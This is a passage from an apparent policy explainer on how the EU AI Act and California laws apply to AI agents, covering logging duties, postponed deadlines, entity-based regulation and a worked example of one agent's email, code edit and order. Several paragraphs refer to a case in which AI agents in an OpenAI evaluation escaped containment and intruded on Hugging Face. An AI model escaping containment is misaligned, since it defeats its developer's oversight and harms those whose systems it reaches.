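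The disclosure duty also does not apply when no person is involved or when the AI is obvious, as with a coding assistant available only to professional developers.

### Logging duties and their new dates

The AI Act's logging rules come closest to the records described in earlier sections. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya's copy of the text, *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the systems, according to the appliedAI Institute.

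These duties were due to begin in August 2026. The July amendment postponed them because the technical standards weren't ready:

| High-risk system | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses, such as hiring, education, credit and law enforcement | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety components of regulated products, such as lifts and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

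Systems on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

Whether a system is high-risk depends mostly on its purpose. The list of high-risk uses includes AI that serves as a safety component in the water supply, so software that controls chlorine levels could need logs. Maya's purchasing agent would not need them, regardless of how much it spends.

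Six months of logs would have been enough in the Hugging Face case, but the rules would probably not have applied there either. The Act excludes research and testing before a system goes on the market, unless the testing takes place in real-world conditions. OpenAI meant its evaluation to be isolated, and a court would have to decide whether an accidental escape counts as testing in real-world conditions.

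The EU's AI Office can order a company that makes both a model and the system built on it to retain the data needed to check its compliance, whether or not the system is on the high-risk list. Such an order can stop the company from deleting logs but can't recover logs that are already gone.

### Regulating the company instead

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, the policy analyst Dean Ball and the law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan propose attaching duties to the large companies that develop the most powerful AI. The rules could apply based on how much a company spends on AI research and development, rather than on the properties of any one model.

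Much of their case is that the alternative triggers are weak. Laws often single out powerful models by the computation used to train them. The AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. But a model can also improve by using more computation when it answers, which the threshold doesn't include. Regulating how AI is used puts the burden on thousands of schools, hospitals and employers who didn't build the system and can't inspect it.

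A company-level duty can also cover what happens before release, such as how a developer secures its models and what it lets them do internally. The Hugging Face intrusion makes the case for such a duty much stronger than it was in 2025. The agents responsible were not a product, they produced little that anyone would think to mark, and what mattered was how OpenAI chose to contain and monitor them.

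Still, there are good reasons to regulate models. A dangerous model is just as dangerous if a small company made it, and distillation lets companies copy some abilities at a fraction of the original cost. Once a model is available to download, people can also use it without going through the company that trained it. The argument for regulating uses is that harm depends on context. The same model can suggest recipes or reject job applicants, and only the employer knows who was rejected.

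California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, combines a computing test with a revenue test. It reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Those developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. Combining the tests seems to suit the largest developers better than using either alone, but it would miss a small company with a copied model. It also would not help a supplier find out whose agent had placed an order.

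### One agent, three acts

Suppose the water company is in the EU, and Maya's agent does three things in one morning. It emails a sales manager to ask about delivery, corrects a line of code in the repository for the company's app, and orders bottled water through an automated checkout. This is how the AI Act applies, following the Commission's guidelines and code:

| Act | Mark on the output | Disclosure by the agent | Log |
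|---|---|---|---|
| Sends the email | A watermark if the text is longer than 200 tokens | That it is an AI, and for whom it is acting | Not required |
| Edits the code | Not required for source code | Not required for the edit itself | Not required |
| Places the order | Not required for a browser action | Not required if no person is involved | Not required |

The email has the most protection, though a typical delivery query is too short to need a watermark. If Maya properly reviewed the draft and sent it herself, the agent would no longer have to disclose itself, but a long draft would still need a watermark.

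The Act doesn't require any sign that an AI made the edit, even though the edit could send the next boil-water notice to the wrong town. If a colleague questioned the change and the agent replied, the disclosure duty could apply, unless it was already obvious that the colleague was talking to an AI. But that duty would cover only the conversation, and the code would remain unmarked.

The order transfers money and has the least legal coverage of the three acts. SB 942 would add no duties to any of them, because none produces an image, a recording or a video. If the agent haggled with a salesperson over the price, it would have to identify itself, but clicking "buy" requires no disclosure. The supplier would have an invoice and the bank a payment record, but neither record would have to show that an agent placed the order.
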